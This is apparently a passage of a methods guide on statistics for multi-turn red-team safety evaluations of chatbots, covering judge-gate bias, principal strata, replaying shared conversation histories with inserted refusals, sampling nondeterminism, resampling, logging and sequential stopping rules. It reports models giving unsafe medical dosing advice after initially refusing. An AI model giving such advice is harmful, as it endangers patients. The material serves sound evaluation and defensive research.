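So far we have assumed that the gate classifies every reply correctly. If the judge wrongly passes an unsafe reply, a conversation that has already failed is counted among those that started safely. Such conversations usually fail again. In *TAF-MED*, 91% of conversations with an unsafe first reply contained an unsafe reply later, compared with 61% of those with a safe first reply.

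The same error rate can do more damage to one model than to another. Suppose two models are equally persistent. After a truly safe first reply each fails 60% of the time, and after an unsafe one 90% of the time. The judge lets through 10% of unsafe replies and makes no other mistakes. In 1,000 conversations, the first model gives 700 safe replies and 300 unsafe ones, so 730 conversations pass the gate, and the failure rate among them is

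(0.6 × 700 + 0.9 × 30) / 730 ≈ 61%.

The second model gives 300 safe replies and 700 unsafe ones, so 370 pass:

(0.6 × 300 + 0.9 × 70) / 370 ≈ 66%.

The gate causes the entire five-point gap. It disadvantages the weaker model here, whereas selection by difficulty usually helps that model, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

A judge made this mistake in an example from *TAF-MED*. GPT-5.4 Mini declined to choose one medicine for a sick infant but then listed several antibiotics. The judge called the reply safe, but both physicians called it unsafe. If the model gave a dose two messages later, the analysis would record that as its first failure, even though the earlier reply was already unsafe.

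Missed failures at later turns instead lower the measured collapse rate. This effect was stronger in the physicians' sample, since the judge put the rate at 54.7% and the physicians put it at 60.1%. The judge counted fewer collapses than the physicians for Claude Opus 4.6 (16 versus 19) but more for Gemini 2.5 Pro (39 versus 36). With 50 conversations per model, these differences may be noise, but they are a reason to check a gate separately on every model.

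A gate can also stop a conversation that should have continued. If the judge mistakes borderline refusals for failures, and those refusals are the most likely to give way later, the remaining conversations will make the model look more robust than it is. Relabelling cannot supply the missing turns afterwards, but a tester can plan in advance to let a random tenth of the stopped conversations continue. Counting each of these as ten in the analysis gives an estimate of what the gate removed.

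### Counting every scenario

The simplest remedy is to report the failure rate over all scenarios alongside the rate among those that passed the gate. *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* (Coppock, 2018) shows how much this can matter, using a study in which researchers emailed American election officials a question about voting. Officials answered 70.5% of the emails signed with a non-Latino white name and 64.8% of those signed with a Latino name. The researchers also wanted to know whether the answers were equally friendly, but they could measure friendliness only when an official replied.

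Among the answers that arrived, those to Latino names were friendly 3.5 percentage points less often, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. When Coppock counted a missing answer as "not friendly", the gap grew to 6 points and was significant. Comparing only the answers that arrived had missed part of the discrimination.

For a red team, the equivalent is the any-turn rate, counting a conversation that stopped because of a failure as a failure. This needs no assumption about what would have happened after the gate. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) says that such combined outcomes in medicine entangle two effects, and the any-turn rate has the same drawback. A reader can't tell from Llama's 90.6% whether the model rarely refuses or rarely sticks to a refusal. The report therefore also needs the share of conversations that passed the gate and the failure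 rate among them, with the counts behind both.

The denominator has to suit the question. Dividing the failures after a safe first reply by all 500 scenarios gives 34.8% for Llama and 60.8% for DeepSeek. Llama seems far better on this measure only because its first reply had already failed in so many scenarios.

Another remedy is to send the later probes regardless of the reply, as *TAF-MED* did. The tester can still analyse the conversations that would have passed a gate. This requires some extra turns, and the later probes have to make sense after any reply. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (2021) describes how they can fail to do so in tests of systems that answer a series of questions about a text. People had written the later questions to follow the reference answers, so the questions didn't always fit after a system gave its own answer. Neutral wording helps, but the probes are then no longer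 tailored to the model's replies.

If a gate has stopped some conversations, the tester can still bound the rate of later failure by assuming first that none of them would have failed later, and then that all of them would have. Suppose *TAF-MED* had stopped at every first reply that wasn't safe. For Llama, 174 of the 219 remaining conversations fail later. Counting the 281 stopped conversations gives a rate over all scenarios of 34.8% if none of them would have failed later and 91.0% if all of them would have. For DeepSeek, the bounds are 60.8% and 86.6%. The ranges overlap too much to show which model is worse. The study actually ran every conversation to the end, and the true rates, 90.0% for Llama and 85.8% for DeepSeek, are both close to the upper bounds, which a gated study could not have shown. The bounds need no assumptions about the stopped conversations, but they may be too wide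 to be useful when a gate stops many of them.

### Comparing the scenarios that pass under both models

Sometimes the tester wants to know how well a model holds to a refusal, which a rate over all scenarios doesn't measure. Medical researchers call the corresponding problem truncation by death. *Causal Inference* (2017) gives the example of a treatment's effect on quality of life when some patients die before anyone can measure it. *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) explains that a dead patient's quality of life is undefined, unlike a censored outcome, which exists but wasn't recorded. Similarly, how well a model holds to a refusal is undefined in scenarios where it never refused.

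The standard solution is to sort cases by what they would do under either treatment. These groups are called principal strata. For two models there are four: scenarios that would pass the gate under both, only under model A, only under model B, or under neither. A comparison of what happens after the gate makes sense only in the group that passes under both. Let *G* be 1 if the scenario passes and *Y* be 1 if the model then fails. The quantity of interest is

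E[*Y*(A) − *Y*(B) | *G*(A) = *G*(B) = 1],

the average difference in failures within that group. In medicine it is the survivor average causal effect.

A doctor can't give the same patient both treatments, so medical researchers have to infer which patients would survive either one. Coppock had the same problem identifying which election officials would answer either name. The bounds for these officials ran from 66 points less friendly to 65 points more friendly. The original study had matched similar officials in pairs, and in the 719 pairs where both answered, the gap was about 5.6 points against Latino names. That estimate assumes that both officials would also have answered if the names had been swapped.

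Red-teamers, however, can run the same scenario on both models and see directly whether it passes under both, so they don't need most of the statistical machinery. They keep the scenarios in which both models gave a safe first reply and compare the models' later failures. Chance still affects which scenarios pass on a particular run, but both models are compared on the same scenarios.

If a study publishes only totals for each model, readers can't make this comparison. In *TAF-MED*, Llama gave a safe first reply in 219 of 500 scenarios and DeepSeek in 371, so the two sets share between 90 (219 + 371 − 500) and 219 scenarios. Based on the totals alone, Llama's failure rate on the shared scenarios could be anywhere from 50 points lower than DeepSeek's to 74 points higher. If we assume that DeepSeek passed every scenario that Llama passed, the range shrinks to between 21 points lower and 10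 points higher. Publishing the label of every reply for each scenario would let readers calculate the actual difference.

The shared group may also be quite unlike the set the tester started with. If two identical models each went through the 2,000 fragile and robust scenarios, about 53% would pass the first gate under both, and three quarters of those would be robust. Further gates widen this difference. *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) notes that the group of survivors in long medical studies can change, so effects at different times describe different populations. A tester who reports a comparison after each of three gates should therefore also repeat each comparison on the scenarios that passed all three under both models.

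A tester who wants a failure rate for the original mix of scenarios can use weighting instead. Suppose 100 scenarios involve a familiar painkiller and 100 involve a riskier drug. The model passes the gate in 40 of the painkiller scenarios and later fails in 28 of those (70%). It passes in 90 of the riskier-drug scenarios and later fails in 27 of those (30%). The raw failure rate among conversations that pass is 55 of 130, or 42%. Inverse-probability weighting counts each of these conversations as one divided by its chance of passing, so a painkiller conversation counts 2.5 times and a riskier-drug conversation about 1.1 times. This restores the original equal shares of the two kinds of scenario and gives a weighted failure rate of 50%.

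This weighting works only if, among scenarios of the same recorded kind, those that passed would behave like those that didn't. Medical statisticians make a similar assumption, called principal ignorability, when they weight survivors, and nobody can check it from the survivors alone. It is doubtful here because the model may have been closer to failing in some painkiller scenarios than in others, for reasons that aren't recorded in the labels. Every kind of scenario also needs a reasonable chance of passing. If only two of 100 pass, each counts fifty times, and one odd reply can change the result. Continuing a random tenth of the stopped conversations avoids the first problem, because the tester sets the probability instead of estimating it. A tester can also assign probes at random after a gate, as some adaptive trials in medicine do with treatments. This makes the probes comparable within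 one model, but the two models' surviving groups still differ as much as before.

### Replaying a shared history

History replay removes this selection. The tester saves a conversation history, restarts each target model from it and samples the next reply. For example, two models could get the same painkiller question, polite refusal and follow-up. Differences in their next replies can't come from which cases passed the gate, because the tester chose the history. Jamil and Schmitt suggest this method, noting that a fixed safe first reply would isolate a model's susceptibility to the follow-ups better than their own design did.

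OpenAI uses a similar method to predict how a new model will behave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They used about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

One objection to borrowed histories is that Llama may be asked to defend a refusal it would never have written, in a style it doesn't use. Its reply may then tell us little about how it behaves after its own refusals. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that earlier replies matter. The researchers replayed finished conversations about tasks such as coding and arithmetic, keeping the user's messages but replacing the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". Among tasks scored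 as right or wrong, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

Some of those changes would have happened anyway, because the same input doesn't always give the same output. The researchers repeated 60 of their most influential single edits twice more at temperature zero, and only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times. So they also replayed a smaller set of conversations without edits, and the edited histories still did better on average. A red team needs the same control, because if it replays only conversations that ended badly, some will end better by chance, whether or not the history was edited.

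Models can sometimes tell that they didn't write text attributed to them in a conversation. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between harmless pairs, such as indie games and blockbusters, and kept the questions on which a model's choice was stable. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's side of the conversation. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the inserted text as foreign in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the method, and never disowned its own text.

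For a red team, how a model acts on inserted history matters more than whether it recognises it. When the inserted text was a complete earlier answer, Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its usual choice in 28% of cases without identifying the answer as foreign, so asking a model whether it noticed anything is a poor check. All eight models in this experiment were more likely to abandon an inserted answer when it contradicted their usual choice. If the same holds for refusals, models that seldom refuse will be the most likely to abandon an inserted refusal, and replay will make them look less persistent than they are after their own refusals. The experiment used choices between kinds of video game, which are very different from medical advice, so this bias is plausible but unmeasured.

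Williams and colleagues measured the effect of borrowed histories in ordinary use. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations begun with either GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 itself, and compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their largest error was a rate 21 times too low, but most of the big errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging for forecasts of rare events, but in a comparison of two models, an error that size could make a 20% rate look like 50%. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are also closely related, and models from different companies may differ more.

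A tester can measure this effect by having each model continue two sets of refusals, one written by model A and one by model B. If model A is more persistent with both sets, the choice of history doesn't explain its advantage. If each model does better with its own refusals, the answer depends on who wrote the history, and the tester should report all four rates instead of one. The tester should also check the formatting. Wang and colleagues found that their testing software had added hidden tags to replayed messages, that Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a clue, and that removing them changed the results.

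Even a perfect replay estimates only how often a model fails after a given history, which may be one the model would almost never produce. Llama's persistence after a refusal matters less to its users than the unsafe advice it gave straight away in 55% of the scenarios. Replay also gives the models the same history only for the next reply, and their histories begin to differ again if the conversation continues. A registration that includes replay should therefore specify where the histories come from, how the tester picks them and how many turns follow, and should include the any-turn rate from complete conversations alongside the replay results.

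## Repeating a test whose outputs are random

Two testers who replay the same saved history can get different replies, because the target model's output is partly random. Before rerunning a study, testers need to decide what the second run should reproduce. They might want every conversation to match word for word. They might want the same distribution of outcomes, so that the model has the same chance of failing, though perhaps in different scenarios. Or they might want only the same conclusion, such as that a new version of the model fails less often than the old one.

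Repeating a conditional protocol gives the same distribution of transcripts as long as the target model, the probes and the judge stay the same, because the rule then gives every possible path the same probability as before. The text itself can vary between runs, except perhaps on a server that the tester operates. The distribution is also more useful to a developer, who wants to know how often users will get a dose without being asked about other medicines. One perfectly repeatable transcript per scenario doesn't show that. *Stochastic CHAOS* argues more broadly for keeping this variability instead of removing it.

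Repeating a test whose outputs are random may lead to a different conclusion. Suppose a team will hold back a model if its measured failure rate exceeds 30%. If the true rate is 32% and the team runs 300 scenarios once each, the measured rate will exceed 30% about 75% of the time. Two such studies will therefore reach the same decision only about 63% of the time, even if both are run correctly.

### Where the variation comes from

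| Source of variation | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Random sampling by the target model | The tester, if the provider accepts the settings |
| The attacking model, if there is one | The tester |
| The judge | The tester |
| Rounding differences on the server | Whoever runs the server |
| Changes to a hosted model | The provider |

The last two rows often apply to the attacking model and the judge as well, since providers usually host those too.

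Testers control sampling through the temperature and sometimes a seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws. Some providers have removed part of this control. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature for Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7. Ignoring the setting is worse than returning an error, because testers could register a temperature of zero and nobody would notice that it had no effect.

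Fixing the seed also doesn't prevent differences caused by rounding, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of additions. This slightly changes the model's scores for the possible next tokens. If the top two scores are nearly tied, which token the model picks can depend on how busy the server is, even at temperature zero.

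In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the lab made the server add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, this fix raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

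The number and type of processors also affect the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports the strongest effects in models that reason at length before they answer, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the reasoning that follows. In the tasks that *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* examined, repeated runs usually diverged within the first few tokens. Setting the temperature to zero delayed the divergence, but some runs still adopted different strategies and reached opposite results.

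Attacker models can add a lot of variation. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, repeated the same automated attack on one model with the same 100 requests. The successes in two independent runs had a correlation of about 0.62. At the attack's success rate of 74%, two runs would give different results for about 15 of the 100 requests.

Judges' verdicts usually vary less, especially at low temperature. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often two judging models changed their verdicts when asked the same question again. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

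Providers can also change how a hosted model behaves without changing its name. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind each model ID stay fixed, but the company may update the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them, which occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. Even a minor difference could matter to a red team, since a new safety classifier might block replies that used to get through. If a tester alternates between two models from the same provider, instead of testing one in March and the other in April, a change in shared software is less likely to affect only one model's results.

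A rerun becomes impossible once the developer retires the model. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, which gave outsiders two months to repeat any study of it.

In a conditional protocol, these effects accumulate. Suppose a conversation has four gates, and each gives the same class as before with probability 0.9 if the rerun has followed the original path up to that gate. The whole path then repeats with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With ten gates, that probability is about 35%. Once a rerun leaves the original path, the tester sends a different probe, so the later replies can't be compared turn by turn.

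The failure rate may still be stable even if a third of the conversations take a new path in the second run, since as many could move from success to failure as from failure to success. Comparing two runs by their failure rates and by the share of conversations that took each branch therefore makes more sense than matching up transcripts.

### How often refusals change

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured this kind of variation for single replies. Four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) answered 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, with five seeds at each, which gave 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Larsen counted a request as flipped at a given temperature if its five responses didn't all get the same label. On average across the four models, 7.8% of requests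 flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

The labels were much more stable than the texts. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5's five responses were identical for only 17.6% of requests, but all five received the same label for 90.8%. Some of the label changes came from the judge, which labeled identical responses inconsistently. This happened for nine of the 154 requests where Qwen 2.5's five responses were identical, and for one of 643 such requests for Llama.

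Flip rates also depend on the mix of requests. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while the 15 about self-harm were the most stable. A set of medication scenarios could therefore have a quite different rate.

For Llama, Larsen also tested how well a few responses to a request represent the full set. The reference was the most common label among all the responses to that request, either at one temperature or across all four. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, assigned the labels.

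| Responses per request | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1 | All temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |

Larsen recommends at least three samples per request, and more at high temperatures. The agreement figures are somewhat inflated because the reference includes the sampled responses themselves. At a single temperature, the reference contains only five responses, so any three make up a majority of it.

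For a red team, the larger problem is using the most common label as the reference. One of Larsen's requests got ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones, so its most common label, "refusal", hides the three full answers. A team that wants the average failure rate doesn't need each scenario's most common label, because one run of each scenario estimates that average without bias.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) warns that testing with few samples substantially underestimates risk. This is true of the risk that a particular prompt will ever fail, which is the best-of-*K* question. But few samples make estimates of the average failure rate less precise, not systematically lower.

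Three samples work less well for conversations than for single replies. With the four gates above and two classes at each, all three conversations follow the same path in only about 52% of scenarios. In the rest, the third or fourth replies may not be comparable, so the tester can't take a majority. The tester could instead sample three replies at every turn and continue with the most common class, but this would almost always discard rare failures that users would still encounter. Three complete runs are also too few to measure the failure rate of one scenario. If the model fails in 30% of a scenario's conversations, three runs will show no failure about a third of the time.

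Larsen tested only four models, all with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so we don't know from this work whether larger models are as unstable. Nepal and colleagues ran ten conversations with newer chatbots from each opening message, and an analyst could calculate how often those ten agreed. Other evidence on newer hosted models comes from tests of judges.

### A study that ended at its reliability check

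In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to learn whether a judging model can predict, from part of a worked arithmetic solution, whether the final answer will be right. They registered reliability thresholds that the judge had to meet before they would test this. The judge missed the decisive threshold in both attempts, so they stopped without testing the original question.

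In the first attempt, the judge estimated the probability that each of four solutions was correct, and later estimated some of them again. The registration required a median rank correlation of at least 0.90 between the two orderings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, but the result was 0.40. The median change in probability was only 0.007, within the permitted 0.03. In about 84% of tasks the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, so the judge gave them nearly identical probabilities. The smallest gap within a task was typically about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so tiny changes in the probabilities changed the order.

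Zhu and Zhang then had a judge rank ten solutions. At least a day later they sent the same 100 requests again, byte for byte. The registration required 99% of the rankings to match exactly, but only 78% did. The judge would have looked reliable by other measures. It made the same first choice in 95 of the 100 cases, and 98.6% of all pairs of solutions stayed in the same order. The registration stopped Zhu and Zhang from switching to one of these measures after seeing the result.

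They first suspected that the provider's system had changed overnight. To check, they registered a follow-up that sent the requests five times a day on two days. Rankings matched 80.5% of the time within a day and 80.0% between days, so waiting made almost no difference. Across four providers, median same-day agreement ranged from 74% to 88%.

They also cite a test on a private server running the kind of software Thinking Machines Lab had recommended. When the server was quiet, 98.7% of well-formed rankings matched, but only 89.3% did when it was handling eight other streams of requests. The test covered one model on one system, but it shows a tester has to check a "deterministic" setting under realistic load.

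The 78% is a poor guide to how often a safety label would change, because a single swapped pair in a ranking of ten counts as a mismatch, and choosing among three labels is a much easier task. The planning mistake is still relevant to red-teaming. Zhu and Zhang set both thresholds without first measuring what the judge could achieve, and they estimate that a pilot with about 2% of their calls would have shown that it could meet neither. A red team that wants to require 95% agreement from its judge should therefore send it a few hundred pilot replies twice before registering that number.

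If agreement is too low, the team can register a vote among several calls to the judge. In Zhu and Zhang's simulation, combining five rankings raised exact agreement from about 80% to 98%. Voting among the judge's outputs doesn't change the earlier answers in the target model's conversation history, as voting among the target's replies would. But it reduces only random disagreement, not mistakes that the judge makes consistently.

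### More scenarios or more repeats

A team with a limited budget has to choose between adding scenarios and running each one more often. With *n* scenarios and *m* conversations per scenario, the variance of the measured failure rate is

between-scenario variance / *n* + within-scenario variance / (*nm*).

The between-scenario variance is large if the model fails much more easily in some scenarios than in others. The within-scenario variance is large if the same scenario often ends differently on another run. The standard error is the square root of the sum. With 300 scenarios, a between-scenario variance of 0.15 and a within-scenario variance of 0.10, it is:

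| Conversations per scenario | Total conversations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 0.024 |
| No limit | – | never below 0.022 |

Running five times as many conversations reduces the standard error by less than a fifth. Running 1,500 different scenarios once each would reduce it to 0.013.

New scenarios may be expensive, however, especially if physicians have to review them. If preparing a scenario costs *c* times as much as running one conversation, the most economical number of conversations per scenario is about

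√(*c* × within-scenario variance / between-scenario variance).

For *c* = 20 and the variances above, this gives 3.7, or about four runs per scenario. If a new scenario takes no more resources than a conversation, it is best to run each scenario once.

A study with only one run per scenario can't separate the variance within scenarios from the variance between them, so the team needs a pilot with at least two runs per scenario. With two runs, the estimated within-scenario variance is half the share of scenarios in which the outcomes differ. If 20% of scenarios fail in one run and pass in the other, the estimate is 0.10.

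The floor of 0.022 applies when the 300 scenarios are a sample from a wider population, such as all the dosing questions that people might ask. When the same scenarios are rerun, only the within-scenario variation remains, so the standard error is 0.018 with one run per scenario and 0.008 with five. Two one-run studies of an unchanged model should differ by less than about five percentage points 95% of the time, and two five-run studies by less than 2.3 points. A team can pre-register this range as its test of whether a rerun succeeded. A larger gap suggests that the model, the judge or the software has changed.

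Results vary more between runs in smaller studies. With 100 scenarios and the same within-scenario variance, the standard error of a rerun would be 3.2 points. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) repeated an automated attack with 100 prompts under five seeds and found standard deviations of up to 4.8 points in the measured safety rate. That figure includes randomness in the attack itself.

### Resampling by scenario

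Running each of 300 scenarios five times produces 1,500 conversations, but they aren't independent. If the model handles one run of the painkiller scenario well, it will probably handle the other four well too. An analyst who treats the conversations as independent gets a standard error of 0.013 instead of 0.024, and a margin of error of ±2.5 points instead of ±4.7.

Turns in a conversation are even more closely related, because each reply becomes part of the history for the next. In *TAF-MED*, the study of dangerous medical requests, each model wrote 1,500 replies across only 500 scenarios.

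A bootstrap can take account of both problems. For 300 scenarios, it works as follows:

1. Draw 300 scenarios at random from the original 300, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each scenario drawn, include all its conversations with all their turns.
3. Calculate the failure rate, or whatever the estimand is.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

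If the study compares two models on the same scenarios, each draw of a scenario should include both models' results for it. The interval for the difference then accounts for scenarios that are hard for both.

Analysts can get the order of resampling wrong. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) compares training methods under five random seeds, and its bootstrap draws seeds first and then prompts within each seed. If each seed gets its own draw of prompts, the bootstrap treats one prompt under five seeds much like five different prompts, so the interval is too narrow for a claim about new prompts. Drawing prompts first avoids this.

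Some scenarios aren't independent either. If a team makes ten of them from one template by changing the name of the medicine, it should resample whole templates. Results collected close together in time can also be related. In their two-day follow-up, Zhu and Zhang got 45 comparisons from only ten rounds of testing, so they resampled the rounds.

### What to log

Other researchers who want to score the replies with a different judge, or restart the model from a saved history, need more than a clean transcript.

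| What to save | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Every request exactly as sent and every response exactly as received | Rescoring and replay |
| The model name that the provider returns with each response | Checking whether a name began to point to another model |
| Times, error codes and the reason each reply ended | Separating refusals from service errors and cut-off replies |
| Replies that the retry rule discarded | Checking that the tester followed the retry rule |
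| The judge's instructions, settings and full output at each gate | Checking that each conversation took the right branch |
| The scenario, run and turn numbers, and any random draw that chose a probe | Resampling by scenario and checking the randomisation |

Saving requests as sent matters because a program doesn't always send what its author intended. In one of Zhu and Zhang's follow-ups, a setting that should have turned off the judge's reasoning never reached the provider. All 100 responses hit the token limit, and none was usable. They also found four cases in which a provider's system didn't behave as documented. In one, a model exceeded a supposedly hard token limit 39-fold. A tester should therefore send a few requests to check that a setting works before registering it.

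Reasoning models make replay harder because their responses can contain blocks of reasoning that the tester has to send back with the next message but may not be able to read. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, the system rejects requests with edited, reordered or partly removed blocks, so a tester who saves only the visible text can't restart the same conversation.

An outside team may not be able to repeat a test exactly, even with a complete log. Anthropic ties the reasoning blocks of Claude Sonnet 5.5 to the account that produced them and any linked accounts. If another account sends them, the system drops them and returns a normal-looking reply from a model that no longer has its earlier reasoning. For a fair comparison, the original team would have to run the replay from its own account, or both teams would have to leave the reasoning out and register that as a different test.

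## Deciding when to stop testing

A red team has to decide when each conversation ends and when the whole study ends. The rule for ending a conversation is part of the test. In *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), for example, the tester tries one strategy after another on a scenario until one succeeds or the allowance runs out. Every scenario gets the same treatment, so stopping at a success only defines the study's measure as the number of strategies needed to reach the model's first failure.

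The stopping rule determines how many scenarios contribute to the result. A tester who ends the study because the figures look convincing is more likely to report a difference that doesn't exist.

### Why repeated checks produce false findings

Suppose a developer compares two equally safe versions of a chatbot on the medication scenarios. The team runs both versions on a batch of scenarios and tests at the 5% level whether their failure rates differ. If the test isn't significant, the team runs another batch and tests all the data again. The team stops only when a test is significant, so each new test is another chance to find a difference that doesn't exist.

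Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gave the overall chance of a false finding when researchers test at the 5% level at evenly spaced looks:

| Number of looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false finding | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% | 53% |

The chance of a false positive grows more slowly than the number of looks because each test reuses the earlier data. But it approaches 100%, so a team that keeps looking will eventually find a "significant" difference between two identical models. Red teams can look much more often than cancer researchers did in 1978, who typically checked their results every four to six months, because a red team's software can update the failure rate after every conversation.

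Repeatedly checking the results and stopping when they look favorable raises the false-positive rate even in a Bayesian analysis. This holds even though the probability of a hypothesis given the data doesn't depend on why the researchers stopped, which leads some statisticians to conclude that they may stop whenever they like. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated trials with 20 looks at the data that stopped once the probability that the treatment worked exceeded 97.5%. About 13.5% of the trials of a useless treatment ended in a false success. To bring that down to 2.5%, they had to raise the threshold to about 99.8%.

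### Planned looks

One solution is to register the number of looks at the data and make each test stricter. With five looks, a threshold of p < 0.0158 at each keeps the overall chance of a false finding at 5%. The threshold is 0.0106 for ten looks and 0.0075 for twenty. Statisticians call this a group-sequential design because the data arrive in groups.

Pocock applied the five-look threshold of 0.0158 to data from a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. By the last look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The p-value was about 0.04, which would have been significant in a trial with a single analysis but was well above the five-look threshold. Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

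The thresholds don't have to be equal. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, compare three common sets of boundaries for five looks:

| Boundary | First four looks | Final look |
|---|---|---|
| Pocock | p < 0.016 | p < 0.016 |
| Peto | p < 0.001 | p < 0.05 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | Very strict at first, then looser | p < 0.04, approximately |

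A team that expects to run all its scenarios would probably prefer the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, because the final test is almost as easy to pass as it would be without the earlier looks. The Pocock boundary makes an early stop more likely but requires stronger evidence at the final test.

These boundaries assume evenly spaced looks, but an outage at a provider can disrupt the schedule for days. Alpha spending lets the team change the timing of its looks. Alpha is the total error allowance, usually 5%. The team registers a function that sets how much of it the team may have spent by the time it has collected a given share of the data. A simple choice is 0.05 multiplied by that share. The team can then spend 0.02 at a first look at 40% of the data, so the threshold is p < 0.02. If the only other look comes at the end, 0.03 remains, and software finds the threshold that gives a 3% chance of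 a first false finding there. That threshold is slightly looser than 0.03 because some of the results that cross it would already have stopped the study at the first look. If the first look slips to 53% of the data, the team can spend 0.0265 there instead. The plan remains valid as long as the results so far did not influence the timing.

A team can also register a futility rule, which stops a study that is unlikely to find the difference it is looking for. Ciolino and colleagues point out that such a rule doesn't increase false positives but makes a real effect easier to miss. Stopping for futility doesn't show that two models are equally safe. To show that, the team needs an equivalence margin, such as two percentage points, and has to keep testing until the data show that the difference lies within it.

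In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied Pocock's group-sequential method to saved results from 206 AI models that take both images and text. They compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models. When two models' scores differed by more than two points, the method usually needed less than 40% of the benchmark to separate them. Pairs closer than 1.2 points typically needed all of it. The method separated 76% of the pairs, whereas a fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55%. This comparison favors the sequential method because it could continue to the end of the benchmark, while the fixed sample could not.

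The method requires that observations be independent, that the number of looks be set in advance, and that there be enough data for the test statistic to be roughly normal. The last requirement is a problem for red teams that study rare failures. If a model fails in 1% of conversations, a batch of 100 will contain about one failure, and the normal approximation will be poor.

### Stopping at a stated precision

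A team that wants to estimate a failure rate can register a target margin of error and stop testing once the margin is that small. The stopping point still depends on the observed rate, as it does when a team stops at a significant result, because the margin for a given number of conversations shrinks as the rate moves away from 50%. To reach ±5 points at the 95% level, a team needs about 384 conversations if the observed rate is 50%, but only 73 if it is 5%. If a model happens by chance to fail rarely in the early conversations, the test therefore ends before further conversations can correct the low estimate.

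Arviv and colleagues widen their intervals to account for checking the results repeatedly. Stopping once the interval narrowed to ±2.5 points skipped 80% of the benchmark, and stopping at ±1.5 points skipped about half. Stopping when more data would hardly narrow the interval skipped 44%, and the final margin was only 0.132 points wider than with the full benchmark.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has released a stopping tool called optstop, described in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026). The tool calculates a credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, and stops testing when the interval is narrow enough or has almost stopped shrinking. It applies these rules both to the repeats of each test item and to the whole group of items. In nine tests, each with about 200 items and ten repeats per item, optstop would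 have cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97%. The scores differed from the full-run scores by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 at most. With pass-or-fail scoring, which most red teams use, the reductions were 59% to 84%. Ten repeats is a lot, and Pilditch expects smaller reductions for leaner designs.

In a simulation with pass-or-fail scores, the tool's 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to the limited sample size and stresses that the tool guarantees an interval's width, not its coverage (how often it contains the true value). A developer deciding whether to release a model needs a guarantee of coverage more than one of width.

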